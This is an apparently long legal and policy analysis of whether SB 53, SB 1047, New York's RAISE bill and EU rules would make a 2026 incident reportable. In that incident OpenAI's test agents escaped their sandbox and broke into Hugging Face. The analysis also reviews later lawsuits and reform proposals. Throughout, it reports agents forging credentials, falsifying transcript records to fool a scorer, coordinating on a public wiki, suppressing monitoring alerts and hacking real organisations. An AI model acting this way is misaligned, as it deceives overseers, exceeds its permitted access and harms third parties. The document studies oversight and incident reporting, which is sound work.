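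A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This statement gives the law's purpose but not the condition that the attack failed to meet. Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI and the investigators published their reports, so his conclusion is weak guidance on whether falsified records count as deception. A court would not have to follow it in any case.

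### The definitions applied

The table assumes that each law or bill had been in force and applied to OpenAI's models.

| Definition | Does it cover the attack? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: access to or theft of model weights | No | Nobody died or was injured |
| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | No on the full-outcome reading; a weak case on the lesser-harm reading | The damage was far below $1 billion |
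| SB 53: loss of control | No | Nobody died or was injured |
| SB 53: deceiving the developer | Disputed | Agents falsified records, but the purpose and the increase in catastrophic risk are contestable |
| SB 1047 | Probably | Agents did what nobody had requested and controls failed, but the incident must also have increased the risk of critical harm |
| First RAISE bill | Very probably | The attack is evidence of an increased risk, even if it did not add to the risk |
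| EU serious incident | Arguable | It depends on the data taken, the cost to Hugging Face and whether the AI Act covers an escape from a test |

The attack fits SB 53's autonomous-crime clause better than the 2025 espionage campaign. OpenAI's staff started the test, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or approved any stage of the break-in. Staff had reviewed the June alert and let the test continue, which the company could point to. But they made that decision two weeks before the intrusion, without realising what the agents would do, so it hardly amounts to meaningful supervision.

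On the lesser-harm reading, a regulator would still have to show that the attack could foreseeably have caused more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The evidence is too weak to establish a foreseeable billion-dollar loss. The regulator could argue that tampering might have spread widely because many companies use material from Hugging Face. An agent did propose a change to one of the company's private code repositories, but the change never reached a live product, and the agents were looking for information about a test, not trying to damage Hugging Face's customers.

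"Loss of control" naturally describes what happened, since the agents spent days on the internet without OpenAI stopping them. That category would probably have applied if the attack had injured one person, even slightly.

In the EU, the attack could be a serious incident if the stolen data included personal information, or if the cost of restoring Hugging Face's systems amounted to serious harm to property. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, and on the broader reading of the Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches, it would have had to report by 25 July, five days after learning its models were involved. But no court has tested the European Commission's view that the Act applies when a model leaves its test environment.

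### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Arnold and Llerena analysed the deception clause in July, before the detailed reports came out. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because they had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

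The METR findings largely establish that some agents used a deceptive technique. An agent that shows one command in its record while running another has used such a technique, even if it is only trying the method out. The agents did this in the real record, which weakens any argument OpenAI could make that these trials were only practice.

Whether this deception was "against" OpenAI is less clear. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, not a member of staff. But OpenAI ran the test and uses such results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a false pass would have misled the company. OpenAI and the investigators also relied on the transcripts to reconstruct the attack.

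The clause also requires that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. Transcripts are part of monitoring, and false entries make them less reliable. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they were trying to get a passing score, not escape oversight. If the clause requires that subversion be the purpose, OpenAI has a good argument that the requirement was not met, unless the test itself counts as a control. Even if it does, a false pass, like the faked web app that METR found, would have overstated the model's abilities rather than hidden them.

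OpenAI's technical report contains a stronger example. On 26 June, an agent used a forged credential to gain administrator control of the package server, and agents forged administrator credentials again in July. A forged credential makes the system treat its holder as someone entitled to access. The agents used this deception to defeat OpenAI's controls, so the argument does not depend on what they expected from a scorer.

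This reading would turn much ordinary hacking into deception, because hackers often pretend to be authorised users. That seems acceptable, since the clause covers only a model acting against its own developer and has a separate risk condition. A more serious objection is that the June forgery did not get the agents into Hugging Face. OpenAI had shut down the compromised server before the agents found another route to the internet. The forgery might therefore be reportable as a separate event, with a deadline running from its discovery in July, without making the attack itself reportable.

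Some of the clearest deception targeted Hugging Face. A METR footnote, quoted in the LessWrong discussion, describes an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocuous and inaccurate description. This deception does not count under SB 53 because Hugging Face did not develop the model.

### Whether the deception showed greater catastrophic risk

Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met the risk condition. It showed that the models were good at hacking, but most improvements in AI make models more capable of causing harm. An attack with limited financial damage and no injuries is also far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

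The August reports make the danger look greater. Working together, the agents did things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. OpenAI found that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several parts.

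People close to the investigation also saw the attack as evidence of a wider danger. Lindsay told the Assembly that it showed AI could now let attackers carry out entire attacks "completely autonomously". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. A regulator could fairly ask OpenAI how the attack could demonstrate this capability without demonstrating an increased risk.

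OpenAI could answer that the attack depended on an unusual combination of conditions. Lindsay listed a highly persistent internal model, an improvised way for agents to communicate, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI also says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity. But the combination could recur, because developers will keep testing powerful models with some safeguards off.

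The wording of the clause gives OpenAI a better defence. The deception itself has to demonstrate the increased risk, and the most alarming part of the event was the coordinated break-in, not the false transcript entries. To apply the clause, a regulator would have to treat the falsification and the break-in as parts of one effort to beat the scorer. That reading is reasonable because the same message board supported both, but OpenAI could still defend a decision not to report. The new evidence makes it arguable that the deception clause applies, whereas in July there was little public evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI.

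### The dispute over the evaluation exclusion

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, because OpenAI had not designed the test to elicit this behaviour.

KQED's description is too broad. SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its deception clause, not in the three categories based on harm. If the agents had injured someone during the same test, the fact that it was an evaluation would not have exempted OpenAI from reporting the injury.

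Arnold and Llerena have the better argument on the deception clause. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to see whether agents could hack practice targets, not whether they would deceive the company, even though an agent may need similar skills for both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, so the company would struggle to argue that it also designed the test to elicit those actions.

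KQED's position has some merit, because anyone who removes a model's safeguards and tells it to hack can expect it to look for unintended routes. A participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that researchers set impossible tasks when they want to provoke cheating, and ExploitGym contained many. But Wijk and colleagues state that the benchmark's developers included these tasks by accident. The case for applying the exclusion would be much stronger if OpenAI had chosen the tasks to test whether its agents would deceive it.

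The agents expected a scorer to check for cheating, but this does not help OpenAI either, because the exclusion should depend on what the developer was trying to observe, not on everything it could have predicted. A university that puts invigilators in an exam hall expects some students to cheat, but it has not designed the exam to make them do so.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill would have covered the incident because the bill had several triggers. The bill's text offers considerable support for this view. OpenAI had asked its agents to attack practice targets, not Hugging Face, so on any sensible reading they were "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Their escape also looks like a critical failure of technical controls.

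The remaining obstacle is the bill's requirement that the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, in this case at least $500 million in damage from crimes by a model. OpenAI could argue that the attack exposed an existing danger, and that the risk fell once the company stopped using the research model. Wiener could reply that the risk was higher while hundreds of agents held working credentials for another company's live systems, and that even a temporary increase required a report.

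OpenAI's account also suggests that the risk may have risen during training. The research model was in training while agents were using the first message board and reaching the internet. If it learned from those episodes to look for similar routes, later escapes became more likely. OpenAI has not established that this happened, but a regulator could ask for the evidence.

Wiener is therefore probably right, though he sounded more certain than the wording justifies. New York's first RAISE bill would have covered the attack more clearly. Its risk condition was looser, so OpenAI could not have relied on the argument that the danger already existed. The break-in was good evidence that OpenAI's agents could commit serious computer crimes without meaningful human intervention.

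The main practical difference might have been the reporting deadline. If the 72 hours ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, a report under either bill would have been due on 23 July, two days after the company disclosed the attack publicly. But OpenAI had discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of its package server. If that discovery met the risk condition, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

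A report on 8 July might not have prevented anything. The Attorney General would have had to understand it within days, and nobody then knew that the agents would attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had already told the server software's maker about the flaw it had found, which partly served as a warning. What the company knew would also have been in dispute. OpenAI says that the message board and its significance were not apparent to its incident response leaders at that time, although another team had seen some of the activity in May.

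### The case against requiring a report

The Cal OES explanation is sensible for ordinary break-ins at AI companies, such as thefts of staff passwords, because an office concerned with catastrophic AI risks does not need a report on each one. But the AI company's own models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and a law could cover such attacks without covering every stolen password.

OpenAI's voluntary disclosure is a stronger argument for leaving the law unchanged. The company went public a day after it linked its agents to the attack, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. It then published its own findings and let outsiders read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. A report under SB 53 could have been much shorter and would have been confidential. On this view, the public learned more from the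 voluntary disclosure than it would have from a report required by law.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but that the work was not finished. The law was a compromise that the governor would sign, and one event outside its scope does not show that its other provisions have failed.

However, OpenAI had help discovering the attack on Hugging Face, which had already detected and announced the intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The alert that led to the discovery came two days later and concerned activity inside OpenAI. Without Hugging Face's evidence, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realise that its agents had attacked another company.

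Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI decide what outsiders could examine. Such disclosure also puts cooperative companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena note, a company that publishes its failures attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

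The disclosure helped at least one competitor. Anthropic's witness at the August hearing said the company had searched its own test records because of the OpenAI incident and found three cases in which its models broke into real organisations.

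## Other breaches during testing, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its models on 30 July 2026. They happened in misconfigured tests, so Anthropic's models may have been following instructions, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Other events that year raised questions about when a developer discovers an incident and how many incidents it has had. Both questions became important in November, when California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

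### Real targets in practice exercises

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the Anthropic cases involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, in tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 placed a malicious package on PyPI, a public library where programmers download code, and the package ran on 15 systems. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that Meta has also said its AI hacked into places it shouldn't have. Cases at Meta and Google involved Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for their developers.

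A faulty test can lead an AI agent to attack a real company. Suppose a tester wants the agent to break into a fictional freight company whose servers exist only inside the sandbox. The tester might mistakenly put a real company's address in the instructions, or leave the sandbox connected to the internet, where the agent might find a real freight company with a similar name and take it for the target. The agent might also see live customer orders on that company's servers, write that the company appears to be real, and continue the attack.

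| What happens | Did the model obey? | Behaviour "other than at the request of a user" (SB 1047)? | Loss of control under SB 53, if somebody is injured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester enters a real company's address | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| The model mistakes a real company for the invented one | It tried to | Arguable | Arguable |
| The model recognises that the company is real and continues | No | Yes | Probably |

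If a tester mistakenly gives an agent the address of a real business, the agent is following instructions when it attacks, and would presumably have stopped if told to. But if it knows the business is real and continues, it is doing something the tester could not have intended.

The case in which the agent confused two companies is harder to classify. The agent stayed within its instructions as it interpreted them, but the tester never permitted an attack on a real business. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so whether this case qualifies depends on whether the limits are judged by the agent's interpretation or by what the tester permitted.

 

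The better view is that the developer's limits count, and a model's mistake about where they lie does not move them.

The mistake could also matter under SB 53's autonomous-crime clause if the agent took money, because a human tester who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of theft. The mistake would make no difference if the agent only carried out a cyberattack.

An agent's written reasoning may show whether it mistook the target for part of the exercise. But a model that has practised on hundreds of invented companies has some reason to assume that the next one is invented too, so developers could attribute many break-ins during testing to this mistake. That explanation helps a developer decide whether to repair the test or retrain the model, but it is a poor reason not to report the break-in, because the hacked company has the same losses either way. The EU's definition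 reflects this better than California's because it depends on the harm the system led to, not on whether the system obeyed.

### When a contractor runs the test

A testing company that has never trained a frontier model has no duty to report in California, New York or Illinois, even if it built the sandbox, wrote the instructions and kept the logs.

This can delay the deadline. If a contractor notices a break-in on 1 March and tells the developer on 22 March, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 22 March. California's Civil Code generally treats a company as having notice of what its agent knows and ought to pass on, which would support the earlier date, but an independent contractor is not always an agent in that legal sense. New York's "reasonable belief" standard has the same problem, because it depends on what the developer believes.

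A contractor that uses the same faulty setup for two developers may also be the only one who can see that the resulting events have a common cause, because each developer sees only its own. Irregular was involved in cases at both Meta and Google. That does not establish that the cases had the same cause, but a regulator would want to ask whether they did.

Even so, the developer is the better choice for the main duty. It knows which safeguards it removed and where else it is using the model, and it should not be able to avoid the duty by paying someone else to run its riskiest tests. A contractor that depends on a few AI companies for its income also has little reason to report one of them. The law could treat the contractor's knowledge as the developer's, which would give developers a reason to require prompt notice in their contracts.

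### Tests left open on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately left some of its tests open and counted the unsanctioned actions agents took over 122 runs. In one UK test, an agent pressured a software maintainer.

An open test has no barrier whose failure marks the start of an incident. Whether an action is unsanctioned depends on what the tester permitted, and testers rarely foresee everything an agent might try. For example, instructions that allow an agent to use public websites for research may not cover whether it can write to the person who runs one. A regulator would need the instructions written before the run, because afterwards the tester could describe the same message as either a breach or a permitted step.

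SB 1047's category for failed controls would fit such a test poorly, because the tester chose not to impose the control. Its category for unrequested behaviour would fit better, if the bill's risk condition were also met. SB 53's deception clause covers deception of the developer, so it would usually not apply when an agent misleads a government tester or a software maintainer.

The institute is not a frontier developer either, so the American state laws would not require it to report. But if it told a developer that the developer's model had injured someone in a test run by someone else, the developer would know of a possible critical safety incident, because SB 53's injury categories are not limited to the developer's own tests.

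### The Australian portal and the date of discovery

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government in September. The agents allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), but this does not establish that they read any patient's records.

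California's deadline runs from discovery, so it would not have started in June. The table shows when a report would have been due if the entry had been reportable and each rule had applied. It uses August 1 and August 31 as the earliest and latest dates OpenAI could have learned of the entry.

| Deadline | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois | 4 August | 3 September |
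| 5 days, as in the EU Code for serious cybersecurity breaches | 6 August | 5 September |
| 15 days, as in California | 16 August | 15 September |

A September report could therefore have been on time under California's rule, even though the agents had entered the portal more than two months earlier. It would have been late under a 72-hour rule unless OpenAI had learned of the entry in the last days of August and reported it at the very start of September.

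California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since no injury is known. Any report would have gone to Cal OES rather than to Australia, and Cal OES has no express duty to warn a foreign government or the victim. A prompt call from the developer would help the people who run a health portal more than a prompt report to Cal OES.

Discovery can happen in stages. A developer may first learn that an agent reached the internet, then that it entered somebody's system, and only later that the data it obtained was private. A deadline that starts at the last stage gives the developer time to be accurate, but also a reason to investigate slowly. Federal rules on breaches of medical records treat a breach as discovered once the organisation would have known of it through reasonable diligence. SB 53 has no such wording, so a developer that never searches its old logs may never trigger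 the deadline, whereas Anthropic's search found events that were months old.

Reuters reports that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. In September, OpenAI published a framework for voluntarily disclosing more breakouts.

### What the number 80 counts

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". This is the state's description of what the company told it. According to NPR, the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers had found.

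State officials have described the number in different ways. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", while The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his office as calling it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". These phrases are not equivalent, because an agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone, for example by opening an account with a cloud provider. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

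A private lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies cites much larger numbers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, describes reports of companies investigating "dozens, then hundreds, then thousands" of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. Its examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report to Philadelphia police and an agent bypassing a paywall to read Georgia's vote-count data. Each of these could count as a loss of control, but few people would consider them equally serious.

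The two lawsuits may not contradict each other, since one number covers a single company's tests and the other covers several companies. The numbers may also count different things. The Hugging Face attack was one event with one main victim, but hundreds of agents took part. If each agent had its own test run, each run could also count as an incident.

The choice can change the size of a penalty. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law, and it has named two OpenAI entities. The figures below use that rate for the attack only as an illustration.

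| What counts as one violation | Number in the Hugging Face attack | Penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| The whole attack | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each agent that joined | About 700 | About $3.5 million |
| Each automated action | More than 17,000 | More than $85 million |

A court might instead count each misleading statement, or each person it could deceive. Much of California's case concerns such statements, and courts have sometimes counted this way in similar cases. The number of escaped agents would then have little effect on the penalty.

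If a reporting law sets penalties per violation, a developer would prefer to count one large incident rather than 700 small ones. But if an incident must cause more than $1 billion of damage to qualify, the developer would prefer to divide the harm among many incidents so that none reaches the threshold. SB 53 has both kinds of rule and does not define "single incident".

The most useful unit for reporting is probably a connected series of events with a common cause, with the numbers of agents, runs and victims listed separately. The OECD's definition already allows a series of events to count as one incident. With this unit, regulators would receive one clear report on the July attack instead of 700 nearly identical ones, and it would still show how many agents took part.

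A count of incidents is also hard to interpret without the number of runs. The UK institute's results come from 122 runs, so a reader can calculate how often something happened. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test alone, and 80 losses of control among 100,000 runs would be a rate 1,000 times higher than 80 among 100 million. A company that searches more thoroughly will also find more incidents, so the 80 at OpenAI and the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July do not show which company's models are safer.

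### A complaint built on older law

Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision. Neither the caption nor the introduction cites SB 53. Press accounts describe two claims, neither for failing to report an incident.

SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which allows a plaintiff to rely on a breach of another statute. But the theories California emphasises do not depend on SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and allowed agents to enter other people's systems.

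The claim about misleading statements avoids most of the problems in SB 53's definition. California has to show that people were likely to be deceived about OpenAI's safeguards, but not that a model intended to deceive anyone or that 50 people were hurt. The California Attorney General's Office contrasts OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight with the signs of escape that the company allegedly missed or ignored in the weeks before the attack.

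Broadly, a public nuisance unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Reuters reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services. At a press conference, Bonta compared AI models to cars and toys, which companies must not build or test without proper safeguards if they can hurt people.

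This claim looks harder to win. California courts have accepted public nuisance claims against companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers, but lead paint was already in a great many houses. OpenAI's agents have far fewer known victims, and the complaint relies partly on possible harm to power grids, hospitals and anyone else with a connected computer. OpenAI could argue that a risk of future attacks is not yet an interference with the public. The state would answer that agents have already broken out repeatedly, which is one reason the number 80 matters to its case.

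California also calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also requires foreseeability, but proving it would not make the attack reportable as a materialised catastrophic risk if the harm fell far short of the law's fixed threshold for casualties or dollar damage, which a nuisance claim does not have to meet.

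The state has not explained why it did not bring a reporting claim. Cal OES had already testified that the attack did not meet the threshold, and a claim under the deception clause would have required a court to resolve several disputed terms. The law's limits are clearest in the complaint, where California alleges more than 80 losses of control. SB 53 makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

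### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face attack, the company's stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

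The breaches at Anthropic and Meta support the first point, which is a reasonable objection to suing only one company and suggests that California needs rules for the whole industry. The point is less useful as a defence, because other companies' failures would not make OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards accurate.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. In *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Bonta's office says the company has not answered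 its detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem remains unknown. Both accounts could be partly right, since OpenAI could publish long reports on one attack and still withhold details of many others. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

### What a court can obtain

In its lawsuit, California is asking a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, return money it obtained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties. A report to Cal OES does not by itself lead to any of these.

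Litigation can also produce far more detail than the incident reports SB 53 requires, which need to give only a few basic facts. Each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Much of what emerges in court may become public, whereas incident reports are confidential. State lawyers can act to protect evidence even before a lawsuit. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

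But a lawsuit is slow, and it usually starts with something the government already knows. Bonta sued four months after Hugging Face announced the attack. A reporting duty can alert the state to events within days, including ones that no victim or journalist has noticed. It applies to every covered developer, and nobody has to prove wrongdoing first. If California had required a short report on each loss of control, it would not have needed an investigation to learn about 80 of them, and it could have compared them with reports from OpenAI's competitors.

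The two methods can also interfere with each other. California's complaint draws heavily on what OpenAI chose to publish, including its disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and a later research report on why more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. NASA's aviation reporting system avoids this by protecting people who report from punishment, but a government could hardly promise an AI company immunity for every attack it admits to. A legal duty to report also reduces the problem, because a developer that stays silent breaks the law and so gains less from silence than it would under a voluntary system.

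## The proposals to rewrite the definitions

OpenAI, California's governor and outside lawyers have each proposed, since the attack on Hugging Face, that developers report or disclose more than SB 53 requires. None of the proposals makes reporting or disclosure conditional on someone being hurt. They differ on what should replace that condition and on who should decide doubtful cases.

Three invented events help to compare them:

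- **Escape.** An agent under test finds a flaw in its sandbox and reaches the open internet. It reads some public web pages, and an engineer notices after an hour and shuts it down.
- **Break-in.** An agent under test breaks into a small software company's network and copies its unreleased designs. The company spends a few thousand dollars securing the network again.
- **Caught lie.** An employee of the developer asks an agent to update some internal software. The agent skips a required security check and writes in the log that it ran the check. A monitoring program flags the entry within minutes.

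SB 53 probably makes none of these reportable at present. The first two injure nobody and cause little or no damage, and the lie would be reportable only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

### A definition fitted to one attack

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company defines these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

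This wording avoids several of SB 53's difficulties, because a developer would not have to find an injury, estimate a billion-dollar loss, work out what the model intended or decide whether a person was supervising it. The attack on Hugging Face fits almost all of the wording.

The definition excludes many other events. Because it joins its two parts with "and", it would not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any records. It also would not cover the agents that used the German site DseWiki as a message board, at least when they only posted there, since anyone could edit the site and the agents took nothing confidential by posting. The definition also leaves out a model that attacks its own developer's systems. OpenAI asked for stronger protection against models getting around internal security controls, but as a safeguard separate from its definition of an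 incident.

The amendment is also limited to training and evaluation, so it would not apply to the two agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring while doing ordinary coding work for its staff. Nor would it apply if a customer's agent broke into a company by itself.

The word "could" creates the opposite problem, because an agent that breaks into a practice server has arguably shown conduct that could get past a real company's defences. The wording might therefore cover every success in a hacking test. A drafter could fix this by requiring that the agent act against a real third party.

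The sentence OpenAI published describes a duty to monitor but does not specify whom the developer must tell. Legislators would have to add the conduct to SB 53's list of critical safety incidents, or write a separate reporting duty, before Cal OES could rely on receiving reports of it.

### Leaving the decision to the developer

OpenAI has also adopted a disclosure policy. In early September, Reuters reported that company officials had known about the DseWiki episode and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

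OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six reports. Misalignment here means, roughly, a model behaving in ways its developer or user did not intend. Employees flag possible cases, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI may publish a case before it has finished investigating or fixed the behaviour. The company said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported.

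The first six reports covered behaviour that would not meet any harm threshold. Some models hid mistakes from users, and others inserted instructions for future versions of themselves. In October 2025, a model could not find a source it needed, uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and then tried to cite it. In April 2026, agents that were supposed to work only with local files had trouble sharing them, so one put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link.

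The April case would have been useful to a regulator because it showed agents using an outside website to pass material to one another, weeks before OpenAI's agents began doing so on DseWiki. An official who read about it in April could have asked what would stop agents from using other sites the same way.

However, OpenAI still decides what to publish. It said it did not disclose the DseWiki episode because it resembled earlier cases. It could give the same reason again under a policy aimed at informing people about new behaviour. Repeats matter to a regulator because they may show that a fix has failed. OpenAI intends to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

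The policy also sets no legal deadline. The October 2025 case became public eleven months later. OpenAI has since moved faster, and it described the monitoring incident two weeks after finding it on 6 October. According to CNA, the six reports were not a complete account of known cases, and OpenAI warned against using them to estimate how often models misbehave.

In a policy statement the same month, OpenAI promised to build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". Such standards could define what a good report contains sooner than a legislature would. But they would not bind a company that declined to join, and a company could not be fined for leaving.

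### Surprise, dangerous ability and failed safeguards

Arnold and Llerena start with what a government would learn from a report. They suggest requiring a report when an event is unexpected, indicates advanced abilities in a high-risk field such as biology or hacking, or shows a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but an event could be reportable without either. Under their proposal, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack without first determining whether its agents had deceived anyone.

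Legislators could work from these criteria but would need to tighten the wording in a statute. It is unclear whose expectations determine whether an event is "unexpected". If a developer wrote in its test plan that agents might well escape, it could argue that an escape was expected. Companies that predicted the most problems would then have the least to report. A statute could avoid this by comparing events with what the developer had told the regulator to expect, for example in its published safety framework.

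Dangerous ability is also an awkward trigger, because a model can show it without anything having gone wrong, and it has no obvious date from which to count a reporting deadline. If a model earns a record score in a hacking test, officials should know, but a periodic summary would serve them better than an incident report.

A failed safeguard is easier to establish. If an agent reached the internet from a sandbox that was meant to block access, the logs will usually show it, whatever the agent was trying to do. But read literally, this criterion would also cover a monitoring program that crashed for ten minutes overnight.

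Arnold and Llerena accept a broad definition because they want the basic reporting duty to be light. They would keep today's narrower categories for more demanding disclosures. At the very least, they would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm results.

They also want agencies to have a narrow power to adjust the scope of reporting by rule. Once officials understand a type of event well, another report of it may teach them little, and they could stop requiring such reports. The regulator would then decide when a behaviour had become too familiar to report, whereas OpenAI made that decision itself when it kept quiet about DseWiki.

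A developer might object that it is hard to plan around a definition an agency can change, especially when violations carry a fine. Letting the agency change the definition only for reporting purposes, and requiring notice before a change takes effect, would address much of this objection. New York's new office may already have enough authority to try this, but California would need a new law.

### Loss of control without an injury

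On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, he wanted developers to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hackings like the recent ones.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and Cal OES, the office that had found the Hugging Face attack below the reporting threshold, when developing it. The 85-page report proposes extending disclosure to loss-of-control scenarios such as that attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). CalMatters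 reports that it would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

If legislators simply deleted SB 53's injury requirement, the undefined phrase "loss of control" would decide nearly every case.

Under a strict definition, a developer loses control only when it cannot stop the model. The invented escape would not count, because an engineer shut the agent down as soon as she noticed. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted the change, might not count either, because OpenAI could probably have stopped its agents at any time, even though for days it did not know what they were doing.

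Under a loose definition, a model is out of control whenever it does something its developer or user has not permitted. This definition covers all three hypothetical events, but also the office agent that deletes signed contracts while clearing out old drafts.

A definition between these two would count a model that acts outside its limits when nobody responsible for it knows or nobody can promptly stop it. The escape would qualify because the agent was online unnoticed for an hour, and the break-in would qualify if nobody was watching. The caught lie might not qualify, because monitoring flagged it almost at once. Legislators would still have to decide how long an agent must go unnoticed, and whether its limits include the purpose of its task or only technical barriers.

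The November recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could partly make up for the lack of a reporting duty on contractors that test models. They also call for baseline standards for all AI companies. But the report addresses only catastrophic risk, and CalMatters notes that it does not explore threats to mental health. The recommendations would therefore not change whether an incident must be reported when a chatbot flatters a patient into giving up his medication.

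These proposals still need legislation. California legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly to enact "full incident reporting" after he takes office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom wants Congress and President Trump to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum. Scott Wiener, newly elected to Congress, has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

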